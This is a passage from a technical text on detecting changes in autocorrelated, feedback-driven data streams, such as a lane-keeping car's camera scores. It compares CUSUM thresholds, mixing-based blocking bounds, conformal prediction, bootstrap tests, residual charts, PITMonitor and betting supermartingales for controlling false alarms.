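With exponentially distributed data and the same autocorrelation, the average run length fell to 4,685 at φ = 0.9 and to 823 at φ = 0.25. Weaker correlation made the result worse because it led to batches of only four observations, whose means are still strongly skewed. For waiting times in a simulated queue, the average run length was as low as 408. Image scores based on squared distances are usually skewed too, so a designer should check the distribution of the batch means as well as their correlation.

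### Blocks with gaps

Mixing coefficients can be used to bound the harm that the remaining dependence can do. Mixing is the fading of dependence between past and future as the time gap grows, and the coefficient β(g) measures the dependence that remains across a gap of g frames. Learning the past changes the probabilities of events after the gap. β(g) is the largest such change for each possible past, averaged over all pasts. It is 0 if everything after the gap is independent of the past.

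The statistician Bin Yu published a widely used blocking lemma in 1994. Cut the stream into N blocks, with gaps of g frames between them, and ignore the frames in the gaps. Then for any alarm that uses only the blocks,

P(false alarm) ≤ P₀ + (N − 1) β(g),

where P₀ is the false-alarm probability if the blocks were independent of each other. The proof replaces the blocks with independent copies, one at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of any event by at most β(g), and N − 1 replacements make all the blocks independent.

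Thinning is the special case in which each block is a single frame. For a first-order autoregression with normal disturbances, β(g) is approximately φᵍ/π at large gaps, or 0.015 when φ = 0.9 and the gap is 29 frames. Thinning at that gap keeps about 2,500 frames per hour of driving, so the hourly penalty is 37, which makes the bound useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A gap of 96 frames, or 4.8 seconds, brings the hourly penalty below 1%.

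Longer blocks waste less of the stream. With blocks of 200 frames and gaps of 86, the alarm uses 70% of the frames for the same hourly penalty. Dependence within a block does no harm if the engineer treats each block as a run and calibrates on its peak score. The reference blocks then count towards N as well, so the gaps must be somewhat longer. To keep P₀ at 1% an hour, the peak procedure needs about 100 hours of reference driving. The alarm also cannot detect anything during the gaps, so covering them requires a second alarm, which uses part of the permitted false-alarm probability.

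The penalty accumulates while the alarm runs. With thinning to every 96th frame, it reaches about 1% in one hour and 10% in ten hours, and after roughly 100 hours the lemma provides no guarantee. An alarm that runs indefinitely would need increasingly long gaps. For φ = 0.9, if the i-th gap is long enough to make β at most 0.01/[i(i + 1)], the penalties add up to no more than 1% however long the alarm runs. The first gap is then 40 frames, and the thousandth is 164 frames (8.2 seconds). This schedule is practical, but it works only if the designer knows how fast β falls as the gap lengthens.

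Low autocorrelation doesn't guarantee that β is small, as an example in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) shows. The series starts at a random number between 0 and 1, and each new value is the average of the previous value and a fair coin toss counted as 0 or 1. Values ten steps apart have a correlation of only 0.001, yet β never falls. In binary notation, each step shifts the digits one place to the right and puts the new coin toss in front. A value 100 steps later still contains every digit of the current one, so anyone who reads it exactly can recover the past.

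If a sensor rounds its readings by recording only the first ten binary digits, values ten steps apart become exactly independent. So β can be at its maximum because of details too fine for any real alarm to detect, and an estimate from the autocorrelation can be far too high or far too low.

A model of the closed loop can be used to bound β. *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction* (Lee and Matni, 2024) gives the bound β(g) ≤ Γρᵍ for stable linear systems with normal noise. The paper sets ρ to the system's spectral radius, which is φ for the lane-keeping car. This makes Γ infinite in the printed formula, because dividing the system matrix by its spectral radius puts an eigenvalue exactly at the limit of stability. A slightly larger ρ keeps Γ finite. With φ = 0.9 and the best choice of ρ, keeping the hourly penalty at 1% requires a gap of about 165 frames under the bound, compared with 96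 under the exact coefficient. The longer gap is tolerable in exchange for a guarantee, but a camera and a neural network have no such simple model.

### Conformal thresholds on mixing data

Recent work on conformal prediction has tightened these bounds for a narrower task. Conformal prediction applies the peak procedure to n single scores instead of whole runs, and α is the permitted probability that the next score exceeds the threshold. It often works well on time series even though they are not exchangeable, and several papers have tried to explain why.

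Zheng and Proutiere (2024), in *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data*, proposed thinning reference data from Markov chains. If they keep every K-th score, the blocking lemma limits the extra error to 2(n/K)β(K). They choose K = ln n / ln(1/ρ), where ρ is the rate at which the chain forgets its past. For n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.9, K is about 87, which leaves roughly 115 scores and an extra error of at most 0.8 percentage points.

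Their bound for the full reference data was much worse, which seemed to favour thinning. But Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, found a better bound for the full data. If the stream is stationary (its joint distribution doesn't change over time) and the designer fixed the scoring rule using other data, then

P(next score exceeds the threshold) ≤ α + the smallest value of [τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ)] over all gaps τ.

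For n = 10,000 and φ = 0.9, the extra term is about 0.7 percentage points without thinning. The proof deletes τ scores between two stretches of the stream. This makes the stretches nearly independent, so swapping their order hardly changes the joint distribution. The deletion moves the rank of the threshold by at most τ places. Barber and Pananjady also construct streams that lose almost a quarter as much as the bound allows, so the general bound can't be made much smaller.

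This limits the false alarm probability for a single check at a time fixed in advance. A threshold set from 10,000 consecutive frames at a nominal 1% level will flag that frame with a probability of at most 1.7% if nothing has changed. The limit holds for every later frame taken alone, so on average at most 1.7% of unchanged frames are flagged over any period. But it doesn't limit how the flags cluster, which a martingale or a CUSUM depends on. Adding up the limits for single frames doesn't help either, because at 72,000 frames an hour the extra 0.7 points per frame sum to far more than 100%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* covers both the next observation and the average over a test window, with a penalty that again grows with the number of blocks.

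Zhai and colleagues come closer to an alarm. They ask whether the share of observations under the threshold in one future window is low enough to indicate a real change. For n reference scores and a window of m scores, they prove that this share is approximately normal in large samples, with standard error

√[V′(1/n + 1/m)],

where V′ is the long-run variance of a series that is 1 when the score is under the threshold and 0 otherwise. To estimate V′, they divide the reference data into blocks and measure how much the share varies between blocks.

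Suppose there are 10,000 reference frames and 90% of scores should be under the threshold, but only 85% of the latest 1,000 frames score under it. If the frames were independent, this would be five standard errors below the target. For normally distributed scores with φ = 0.9, V′ is about ten times as large as for independent frames, so the shortfall is only 1.6 standard errors and could well be chance. This factor is smaller than the 19 for the scores themselves because whether each score is under the threshold is less correlated from frame to frame than the score itself.

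The test doesn't require β to fall, and it covers the coin-toss example, but dependence must fade fast enough for V′ to be finite. Zhai and colleagues separately treat some series whose dependence fades more slowly, where the share may not be approximately normal. For these, they repeat calibration and then evaluation on many stretches of historical data and use the spread of the results. In both cases, the guarantee applies to large samples and a single window chosen in advance.

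### Raising the CUSUM threshold

An engineer can also leave the stream as it is and raise the threshold h. *A distribution-free tabular CUSUM chart for autocorrelated data* (Kim, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2007) develops this into a general method. The CUSUM is distribution-free in that its threshold depends on the data only through the standard deviation and the long-run variance V. The engineer chooses k and the average run length, then solves the run-length formula for h.

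The table applies this to the CUSUM with k = 0.5 and an average run length of 940 frames. The same approximation gives the delay for a shift of one standard deviation.

| φ | Threshold h | Average delay in frames | Delay at 20 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 seconds |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 14 | 0.7 seconds |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 25 | 1.2 seconds |
| 0.9 | 59 | 91 | 4.6 seconds |

At φ = 0.5, a car at 100 km/h travels 34 metres before the alarm sounds, compared with 14 metres for independent frames. Most of this delay is unavoidable because dependent frames carry less information than independent ones, but thinning would add to it. The thinned CUSUM with a gap of 29 had an average run length of 620 kept frames, or about 18,000 original frames, and a delay of 14 seconds. A CUSUM on every frame with h = 112 had the same average run length and a delay of about 10 seconds.

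The formula still underestimates the run length when the correlation is strong and the threshold low. In one of Lee's simulations, an ordinary CUSUM designed for an average run length of 10,000 on independent observations lasted 74 observations on average at φ = 0.7, whereas the formula predicts about 22. Kim and colleagues therefore use a smaller allowance, k = 0.1, and take batch means first if neighbouring observations are correlated above 0.5. A smaller k requires a higher threshold, so the sum takes longer to reach it and behaves more like the continuous path that the formula assumes.

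In practice V is unknown. Lee, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Monitoring autocorrelated processes using a distribution-free tabular CUSUM chart*, added two automatic ways to estimate it from reference data. The simpler one works as follows:

1. Divide the data into batches and calculate the correlation between neighbouring batch means.
2. Lengthen the batches until this correlation is clearly below 0.4.
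3. Treat the batch means as a first-order autoregression, and multiply their variance by (1 + r)/(1 − r), where r is their correlation.
4. Multiply the result by the batch length to get V for single observations.

The other estimator uses overlapping batches and measures how much the running average varies within each one. It is harder to program but gave shorter detection delays when the correlation was strong. The table compares it with the batch-means chart at φ = 0.9, using Lee's simulations. Each entry is the average number of observations until the alarm, and the target was 10,000 when there was no shift.

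| Data | Batch-means chart | Distribution-free CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, no shift | 11,051 | 11,567 |
| Exponential, no shift | 4,685 | 11,897 |
| Normal, shift of 0.5 standard deviations | 1,816 | 747 |
| Normal, shift of 1 standard deviation | 307 | 339 |
| Normal, shift of 2 standard deviations | 69 | 158 |

The batch-means chart detects large shifts faster, but only the CUSUM kept its run length on skewed data. On all Lee's test processes, including the queue, the CUSUM with estimated variance had average run lengths between 9,900 and 16,100. A Shewhart chart also kept its run length on normal data with φ = 0.7, but it took 3,251 observations to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, while the CUSUM took 289.

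Fitting a full model of the process is riskier. A CUSUM by Lu and Reynolds, tuned by simulation to a model with normal disturbances, had almost exactly the intended average run length on data from that model. On exponential data with a similar autocorrelation, the average fell to 6,450.

Lee drew new reference data for each of 4,000 repetitions, so these averages can hide large differences between individual alarms. An engineer with a single set of 1,000 frames at φ = 0.9 may estimate V as low as 15 or as high as 26. With a target of 18,000 frames, the actual average run length would be between about 5,900 and 111,000 frames, or between 5 minutes and an hour and a half. A few very long run lengths can raise the overall average to the target even if many of the alarms sound too often. More reference data would narrow the range of estimates, and a cautious designer can use a value of V near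 the top of that range, though this slows detection.

### Block bootstrap

Resampling estimates the threshold without a formula for the run length or the variance. The block bootstrap cuts the reference stream into overlapping blocks of L frames, draws blocks at random and joins them into artificial streams. The engineer calculates the test statistic on each artificial stream and uses, for example, the 95th percentile of these values as the threshold. Greenberg and Mannor could use whole episodes as blocks, but in a continuous stream the engineer has to choose L.

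If the block length L is too small, the joins between blocks destroy much of the dependence. For a two-sided 5% test of the mean of 1,000 frames with φ = 0.9, the false-alarm probability is about 22% with blocks of 10 frames, 8% with blocks of 50 and 6% with blocks of 100. These figures assume unlimited reference data. In a short recording, only a few long blocks are really different from one another, so the estimated threshold becomes erratic.

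### Wild bootstrap

The wild bootstrap avoids joins by reweighting the data in their original order. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton, 2014) applies it to the kernel two-sample test, which can detect any difference between two distributions, not just a shift in the mean. The test suits image features because an engineer may not know in advance what will change.

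The test uses a kernel k(x, y), a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical observations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. It calculates the average similarity within the reference sample, adds the average within the new sample, and subtracts twice the average between them. For suitable kernels, this quantity is zero in the long run only if both samples have the same distribution. With n observations x in the reference sample and n observations y in the new one, it equals the average over all pairs i, j of

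h(i, j) = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ).

The threshold comes from the following steps:

1. Generate weights W with mean 0 and variance 1 from the autoregression Wₜ = e^(−1/l) Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) εₜ, where the ε are independent standard normal numbers and l controls how slowly the weights change.
2. Calculate the average of WᵢWⱼh(i, j) over all pairs.
3. Repeat this many times with new weights.
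4. For a 5% test, report a shift if the original average exceeds the 95th percentile of the weighted ones.

Neighbouring observations get nearly the same weight, so a cluster of similar frames stays together. The weights are positive about as often as negative, so a real difference between the samples largely cancels out of the weighted averages and doesn't raise the threshold. Shuffling also removes that difference, but it breaks up the clusters.

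The proof requires dependence to fade over time, as measured by the τ-mixing coefficient τ(r). This is how far, on average, values after a gap of r steps would have to move to become independent of the past. It must fall fast enough for the sum of r²√τ(r) to be finite, as it is for a stable autoregression. The coin-toss example also meets this condition, because changing today's value moves the value r steps later by at most 2⁻ʳ. The smoothing length l must grow with the sample size n, but more slowly.

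Chwialkowski and colleagues compared the wild bootstrap with the permutation test, both at a nominal level of 5%, on samples with the same distribution. Some samples came from a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm that draws successive, dependent values from a given distribution. Others were synthetic sounds with a slowly changing waveform. The ranges below cover three versions of the wild bootstrap.

| Samples without a difference | False alarms with permutation | False alarms with wild bootstrap |
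|---|---|---|
| Two independent samples of 500 | 4.0% | 1.2% to 7.0% |
| Independent sample and Gibbs sample | 52.8% | 5.2% to 10.5% |
| Two Gibbs samples | 68.0% | 6.0% to 11.0% |
| Sounds, samples of 300 and 200 | 97.0% | 14.5% |
| Sounds, samples of 900 and 600 | 99.5% | 11.4% |

The wild bootstrap removed most of the false alarms, but in several cases they still occurred at two or three times the nominal rate. When the sounds differed, it detected the difference in 60% of trials with the smallest samples and 99.5% with the largest.

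Weights that change too quickly can explain an excess of this size. All these experiments used l = 20. In a simple test of a mean with φ = 0.9, weights with l = 20 reproduce a variance factor of 12.9 instead of 19, so a 5% test gives about 11% false alarms. With l = 100, the factor is 17.4 and the false-alarm probability is about 6%, but estimating the threshold reliably then requires a much longer sample.

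The theory guarantees only that the error rate of one test approaches 5% as the sample grows. It doesn't specify how large the sample must be, and it doesn't cover an alarm that keeps repeating the test. Repeated testing also makes small errors in the threshold more serious. If each test covers the latest 1,000 frames and the block bootstrap uses blocks of 50, the false-alarm probability at φ = 0.9 is 1.5 times the nominal value at the 5% level, but six times the nominal value at the 1-in-72,000 level needed for the car that tests every five seconds. Estimating that threshold also takes enough reference data to include such rare windows.

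## Testing prediction errors instead of raw measurements

Engineers who have a model of the system can remove dependence from the data before they test for a shift. They use the model to forecast each measurement from past measurements and actions, then monitor the prediction error, which is the measurement minus its forecast. Engineers call this error an innovation if the forecast uses the true model, and usually a residual if it uses a fitted one.

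### Why feedback drops out of the errors

The lane-keeping car follows x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t). At step t the deviation x(t) and the control action u(t) are known, so the best forecast of the next deviation is a x(t) + b u(t). The prediction error is

e(t+1) = x(t+1) − a x(t) − b u(t) = w(t).

The rule that chose u(t) doesn't appear in the result. The action could come from proportional control, a neural network or a human driver, and the error would still equal the gust w(t). The errors are independent for the following reasons:

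1. If the controller uses only the past, then x(t), u(t) and all earlier errors depend only on the starting state, the earlier gusts and any random choices the controller makes.
2. The new gust w(t) is independent of all of these.
3. The next error equals w(t), so it has the same distribution whatever happened before.

The errors therefore satisfy the conditional null, and an alarm designed for independent data stays within its stated false-alarm limit. When engineers retuned the car from bK = 0.45 to bK = 0.05, 13% of the raw readings fell outside the old three-sigma limits, but the share of prediction errors outside their own limits stayed at 0.27%.

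Testing prediction errors can also detect a shift that the controller removes from the output. A steady side wind that adds 1 to x at every step, or one standard deviation of the noise, also adds 1 to every prediction error. Integral control removes the wind's effect from the output after about a second, but the errors stay shifted for as long as the wind blows. The CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 detects the shift after about ten errors, or half a second.

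The first step fails if the controller can sense a gust in advance. Suppose b = 1 and a wind sensor lets the controller cancel half of each gust, so that u(t) = −K x(t) − 0.5 w(t). The true model's errors still equal w(t), but they are now correlated with the action, which makes the model hard to fit. Solving the control rule for w(t) and substituting it into the plant equation gives x(t+1) = (a − 2K) x(t) − u(t). A regression would therefore fit the data perfectly with an estimate of −1 for b, which has the wrong sign. A milder version of this bias can occur when a fast inner control loop reacts to a gust between two recorded frames.

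### Noisy measurements and the Kalman filter

A real sensor measures y(t) = x(t) + v(t), where v is measurement noise. If engineers forecast from the latest measurement alone, v(t) enters two successive forecast errors with opposite signs. With a = 0.95 and a noise variance of 1, successive errors have a correlation of −0.33.

The Kalman filter avoids this by keeping a running estimate z of the true state, along with its variance P. At each step it does the following:

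1. Forecast the state as z⁻ = a z + b u, with variance P⁻ = a²P + 1.
2. Calculate the innovation y − z⁻, which has variance S = P⁻ + 1.
3. Correct the estimate to z = z⁻ + (P⁻/S)(y − z⁻), with variance P = P⁻/S.

In this example S settles at 2.55. If the model is right and the noise is normal, each innovation has mean 0 and variance S given all earlier measurements and actions, so the innovations are independent. The forecast accounts for the action exactly, so feedback again has no effect on the innovations. The effect of the side wind now builds up over a few frames and moves the mean innovation to 1.6, again one standard deviation.

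It is harder to calculate how well such an alarm detects a change. Sun and Zou (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection in Autoregressive Models*, attribute this to the error in the state estimate. They study a sensor that records pure noise until a hidden autoregressive disturbance begins. The exact CUSUM would need a separate likelihood calculation for every possible starting time, but their version uses a single recursive calculation that treats the disturbance as if it had begun with the first observation. They prove that its delay is still the best possible to first order for long average run lengths. But their observations are independent before the change, so the result doesn't cover systems whose ordinary data are dependent.

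### Known transition probabilities

The same cancellation occurs in a Markov decision process, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action. Let T₀(s, a, s′) be the probability of moving from state s to s′ under action a before a change, and T₁(s, a, s′) the probability after it. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product with two factors per step, one for the controller's choice of action and one for the transition. The controller's factors are the same before and after the change, so they cancel in the likelihood ratio. Each step contributes only

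T₁(s, a, s′) / T₀(s, a, s′).

If nothing has changed, the expected value of this ratio, given the past and the action, is at most 1. Ville's inequality therefore limits the probability that the running product of these ratios ever reaches a high threshold, under any controller.

The controller still affects how quickly an alarm detects a change. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate this with a warehouse where the distribution of demand changes. The state is the stock level, and the action is the size of the next order. For a long average run length γ, the delay is roughly log γ divided by the average evidence per step. In a warehouse with room for 20 units, the ordering rule that was cheapest before the change yielded 2.56 units of evidence per step, and the most informative rule yielded 8.45. For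 γ = 10,000, the leading term of the delay is 3.6 steps with the cheapest rule and 1.1 with the most informative one. A likely reason is that any demand above the stock level empties the shelf, so different levels of high demand look the same when stock is low.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest using the lower-cost rule until the evidence of a change passes a low threshold, then the more informative rule until the evidence falls back or passes a higher threshold. In one setting, this reduced the average cost from 5,678 to 5,051, compared with 4,229 for a controller that knew when the change occurred. They chose the thresholds to minimise cost and report no false-alarm rates.

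A car has a similar problem with worn brakes. If the brakes lose part of their effect, b falls and the prediction error shifts in proportion to u(t), so the alarm can detect the fault only while the car is braking.

### How much of a lasting shift remains

The side wind pushes the car anew at every step, so every prediction error contains its full effect. If a dirty lens adds a constant d to every image score, and the scores follow an autoregression with coefficient φ, only the first error after the change shifts by the full d. From the next frame on, the forecast also rises by φd because it uses the previous shifted score, so the error shifts by only (1 − φ)d.

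*Control charts for monitoring the mean of AR(1) data* (Wieringa, 1998) derives how testing prediction errors affects alarms. At φ = 0.9, the raw scores have 2.3 times the standard deviation of the errors. A shift of one raw standard deviation therefore moves the mean error by 2.3 error standard deviations in the first frame, but by only 0.23 in every later frame. When φ is negative, the later errors contain more than the full shift.

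In a closed loop where the forecast includes the actions, the remaining share is 1 − a instead of 1 − φ. If a = 0.95 and the camera starts to misjudge the lane centre by d, only 5% of d remains in the prediction errors after the first frame, whatever the gain. Prediction errors therefore reveal new forces on the car well but a constant sensor error poorly.

However, forecasting doesn't destroy information about a lasting shift. Wieringa's formula for the later errors amounts to dividing the shift, measured in raw standard deviations, by √D, where D is the variance factor (19 at φ = 0.9). Setting correct limits for the mean of n raw scores reduces its sensitivity by the same factor, so averages of errors and averages of raw scores are about equally sensitive over long windows. Alarms based on single values are less sensitive with errors than with raw scores, because a single raw score contains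 the full shift.

Ellens, Kuhn and colleagues (2018), in *Changepoint Detection for Dependent Gaussian Sequences*, find the same loss for a broader class of time-series models. They calculate the likelihood ratio for every possible change point in a sliding window and set a different threshold for each, so that a false alarm is about equally likely at any point. They limit the false-alarm probability per window rather than the average run length, which permits many false alarms close together. With their settings of 50 observations per window and a 1% limit, a 20-frame-per-second camera would fill 1,440 separate windows an hour and still produce about 14 false alarms.

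The likelihood ratio depends on how the shift enters the process. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, show that if φ is known and only the constant added at each step changes, as with the side wind, the ratio is the same as for independent data. The CUSUM of the errors is then optimal in the same sense as it is for independent data. If φ changes too, the errors become correlated after the change, and detection can be much slower.

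### Residual charts and adjusted limits

Wieringa compared two Shewhart-type charts, one that tests residuals and one that tests raw values with limits adjusted for autocorrelation. The residual chart was better for negative φ. The chart with adjusted limits was better for positive φ, except when φ was extremely close to 1. In that case, the first residual after the shift is so large that the residual chart nearly always detects the shift at once.

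Wieringa also tried to restore the missing part of the shift by adding φ times a slow moving average of the raw data to each forecast error. The table compares this modified chart with an ordinary residual chart at φ = 0.9. The figures for the modified chart come from Wieringa's simulations with a moving-average weight of 0.05, and those for the residual chart follow from the normal distribution.

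| Shift in raw standard deviations | Shewhart chart, independent data | Residual chart | Modified residual chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 370 | 367 |
| 1 | 44 | 223 | 67 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The modification makes small shifts much easier to detect but slightly delays detection of large ones. It also reintroduces some autocorrelation, so the limits need further adjustment.

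Other comparisons also favour adjusted limits when autocorrelation is positive. Zhang (1999), in *Comparisons of Control Charts for Autocorrelated Data*, notes that residual charts work for any autocorrelated data but require a model and sometimes detect shifts poorly. Zhang instead proposes charting an EWMA of the raw data, with limits that account for the autocorrelation. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2014), in *The Parameter Selection and Average Run Length Computation for EWMA Control Charts*, report that this chart was more sensitive than residual charts in Zhang's simulations, but by a smaller margin when the autocorrelation was negative.

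Chin nevertheless considers residual charts generally better and easier to design, and also tests charts that look for one large error followed by many small ones. At φ = 0.9, with an average of 500 observations before a false alarm, the best EWMA of the residuals took 29 observations to detect a shift of four error standard deviations, while a cumulative score chart, which weights each residual by the expected pattern, took 8. For a shift of 1.5 error standard deviations, the cumulative score chart took 138 observations and the EWMA took 130, so using the pattern helps only if the first error stands out from the noise.

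### What an inaccurate model does

All of this assumes an accurate model. If the engineer forecasts with an estimate φ̂ instead of the true φ, the error becomes

e(t+1) = w(t) + (φ − φ̂) x(t),

which contains a fraction of the autocorrelated series x. Suppose φ = 0.9 and φ̂ = 0.87, which is about two standard errors too low for an estimate from 1,000 frames. The variance of the errors rises by only 0.5%, and neighbouring errors have a correlation of just 0.034. But this correlation fades slowly, so the long-run variance is [(1 − φ̂)/(1 − φ)]² = 1.69 times that of the noise. A 5% test of the mean over a long window then gives false alarms 13% of the time. If φ̂ is 0.93 instead, the rate falls to 0.5% and the test becomes less sensitive.

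A small change in a process coefficient disrupts alarms that accumulate evidence much more than alarms that test each prediction error separately. Chin simulated charts designed for an average run length of 500 and changed one coefficient of the process by 0.03. Depending on the chart and the coefficient, the average run length ranged from 229 to 1,012 for charts that accumulate evidence, but stayed between 489 and 502 for a Shewhart chart, which tests each error separately. Chin suggests wider limits or more weight on the newest error, both of which delay the detection of small shifts.

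Testing raw data with adjusted limits doesn't avoid the problem, as *Robust design of control charts for autocorrelated processes with model uncertainty* points out. With φ̂ = 0.87, an engineer would calculate a variance factor of 14.4 instead of 19, so a 5% test of the raw mean would give false alarms about 9% of the time.

Outliers in the reference data make the estimate of φ worse. In a set of 1,000 frames, a single frame that is off by ten standard deviations lowers the estimate from 0.9 to about 0.82. *Evaluation of Phase I analysis scenarios on Phase II performance* found that overlooking outliers at this stage can severely affect the finished chart. *Effect of autocorrelation estimators on the performance of the X̄ control chart* uses a bootstrap to adjust the control limits for uncertainty in the estimate, so that the chart can reach a guaranteed average run length.

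The controller does not affect the errors of a correct model, but this holds for a learned model only where it is accurate. A neural network's forecast errors vary with the state, and the network may be least accurate in states that were rare in its training data. The lane-keeping car strays far from the centre much more often after engineers lower the gain. If the network's forecasts are accurate near the centre but biased further out, retuning the controller changes the distribution of the errors even though the plant and the wind are the same. With a bias of one standard deviation, ten consecutive frames outside the central zone are typically enough to trigger the CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

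### Checking the errors for dependence

Engineers should calculate the autocorrelation r(k) of the prediction errors and of the squared errors on runs they didn't use to fit the model. They should also correlate the errors with earlier states and actions. If the model is right, all of these correlations should be close to zero.

Finding no significant autocorrelation in the prediction errors is weak evidence that they are independent when the sample is small. With 1,000 frames, r(k) for independent errors lies within ±0.062 of zero 95% of the time, so the correlation of 0.034 in the earlier example would usually go unnoticed. It takes about 3,300 frames to narrow the range to ±0.034. For an alarm that averages many errors, it is better to estimate the long-run variance directly from batch means, because that estimate includes the combined effect of small correlations at all gaps.

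A wrong model can also pass every check on data from one controller. Suppose a = 0.95, b = 1 and K = 0.45, but the engineer's model has a = 0.5 and b = 0. Both models give the same forecast, 0.5 x(t), so the errors are independent. If the engineer then reduces the gain to K = 0.05, the wrong model's errors become w(t) + 0.4 x(t), and successive errors have a correlation of 0.63. About 2.7% of the errors fall outside the three-sigma limits instead of 0.27%, and a 5% test of the mean over a long window gives a false alarm 70% of the time. The check therefore needs data from at least two controllers, or from runs in which engineers deliberately varied the action.

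### Probabilistic forecasts and PITMonitor

A forecast's uncertainty can depend on the state, so a single number is often not enough. A distance estimate, for example, may be much less certain at 100 metres than at 10. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution F for the next measurement y. The probability integral transform (PIT) is U = F(y), the forecast probability of a value no greater than y. If the forecast is normal with a mean of 10 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, a measurement of 10.5 metres gives U = 0.84.

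If F is the correct distribution given the past and the latest action, the PIT U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever happened earlier. The PITs are therefore independent and uniform even though the measurements are dependent. An engineer can bet against them as if they were p-values, and the resulting score is a test martingale even under feedback. This method requires the full conditional distribution to be correct, which is a much stronger condition than a forecast being right on average. Some other tests need only a bound on the conditional mean.

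The PITs need to be independent as well as uniform. If an engineer uses the long-run histogram of the scores as the forecast for every frame, the PITs are uniform in the long run but as dependent as the scores.

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, introduces PITMonitor, an alarm that checks whether the distribution of the PITs stays the same, without requiring it to be uniform. A forecaster that was slightly overconfident from the start should not trigger it. PITMonitor works as follows:

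1. Rank the new PIT among all PITs so far and convert the rank into a p-value.
2. Place the p-value in one of 100 bins and calculate the multiplier e, which is 100 times the share of earlier p-values in that bin. Each bin starts with a count of one.
3. Update the running score to M(t) = e · [M(t−1) + 1/(t(t+1))], starting from M(0) = 0. The added term starts a new bet at every step, in case the change begins there.
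4. Sound the alarm when M reaches 1/α.

The starting amounts 1/(t(t+1)) add up to 1, so Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to α.

Farran tested PITMonitor on a synthetic benchmark, using a neural network whose forecasts were normal distributions. Each of the 10,000 streams had 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after. With α = 0.05, PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 observations for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for a change that began in a small part of the input space. ADWIN, an older detector that adapts the length of its window, was faster in all three cases, with average delays of 27, 27 and 115, and had a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. But ADWIN does not bound the probability of a false alarm over an indefinite stream.

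PITMonitor's guarantee assumes that the PITs are independent and identically distributed when nothing has changed. The benchmark draws its observations independently, so the 3.8% is not evidence about closed-loop systems. Farran acknowledges that false alarms may increase on streams that aren't stationary, but stationarity alone is not enough for the guarantee to hold. For example, if a forecaster uses φ̂ = 0.87 instead of 0.9, its PITs are autocorrelated and the guarantee fails, even though the forecaster's flaw never changes. The guarantee still holds for a forecaster that is always half a standard deviation too high, because this flaw leaves the PITs independent.

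Sensitivity also declines during a long run. A bet that starts at step t must grow by a factor of about t(t+1)/α to trigger the alarm by itself. With α = 0.05, this factor is about 10¹¹ after one hour at 20 frames a second. If each frame after a change multiplied the bet by 1.5, detection would take 63 frames, compared with 8 for a bet that starts with the full amount. PITMonitor also learns its bets from all earlier p-values, so it adapts more slowly after a long quiet period. Farran suggests using fewer bins or resetting them periodically.

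## Using tests that stay valid under dependence

An engineer can build an alarm without a full forecast distribution if they know an upper limit on the next value's mean, given everything that has happened so far. This works even if the data are autocorrelated and the controller reacts to them.

### Betting against a conditional mean

Let X(t) be a number that is never negative, such as 1 if the network misjudges frame t and 0 if it doesn't. Before the frame arrives, the alarm uses the past to fix two numbers. The first is m(t), a limit that the mean of X(t), given the past, does not exceed if nothing has changed. The second is the bet L(t), which lies between 0 and 1/m(t). The running score starts at M(0) = 1 and follows

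M(t) = M(t−1) · [1 + L(t)(X(t) − m(t))].

The factor is smallest when X(t) = 0, and it is then 1 − L(t)m(t). This is never negative because L(t) is at most 1/m(t). The past includes all earlier frames and control actions, so m and L can depend on what the controller has just done. The expected next score is

E[M(t) | past] = M(t−1) · E[1 + L(t)(X(t) − m(t)) | past]

= M(t−1) · [1 + L(t)(E[X(t) | past] − m(t))]

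≤ M(t−1).

The first two lines hold because the past determines M(t−1), L(t) and m(t). The third holds because L(t) is not negative and E[X(t) | past] is at most m(t). A score like this, which never grows in expectation, is called a test supermartingale.

This proof keeps E[X(t) | past] in the second line because the hypothesis already limits that conditional mean. A proof for independent data would replace it with the ordinary mean E[X(t)], much as the conformal martingale proof dropped the conditioning on the past from its central line.

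Ville's inequality then applies. If we stop the score when it first reaches 1/α, the stopped score still has an expected value of at most 1. It is at least 1/α whenever the alarm sounds, so the probability of an alarm is at most α. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) uses the same argument for values between 0 and 1 and states that "no independence is required".

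Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, propose this test for deployed models. X is the model's loss on each new example, and m is a fixed limit on the risk. The null hypothesis is that the expected loss given the past is at most m. This expected loss equals the ordinary risk only if the data are independent. The test also needs the correct answer after every decision. In a car, that answer isn't normally available, so engineers would have to compare the camera's estimate with the reading from a second sensor, such as radar.

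### Repairing the two-state example

In the earlier example of clustered errors, an alarm that used the long-run error rate, m = 0.1, for every frame had a false-alarm probability of 16% to 21% instead of 1%. Setting m to the error probability given the previous frame fixes this, so m is 0.6 after an error and 0.0444 after a correct frame.

After an error, the old bet of L = 2 is now too large because it exceeds 1/0.6 and could make the score negative, so the table uses L = 1 there.

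| Previous frame | m | L | Factor after an error | Factor after a correct frame | Expected factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1 |
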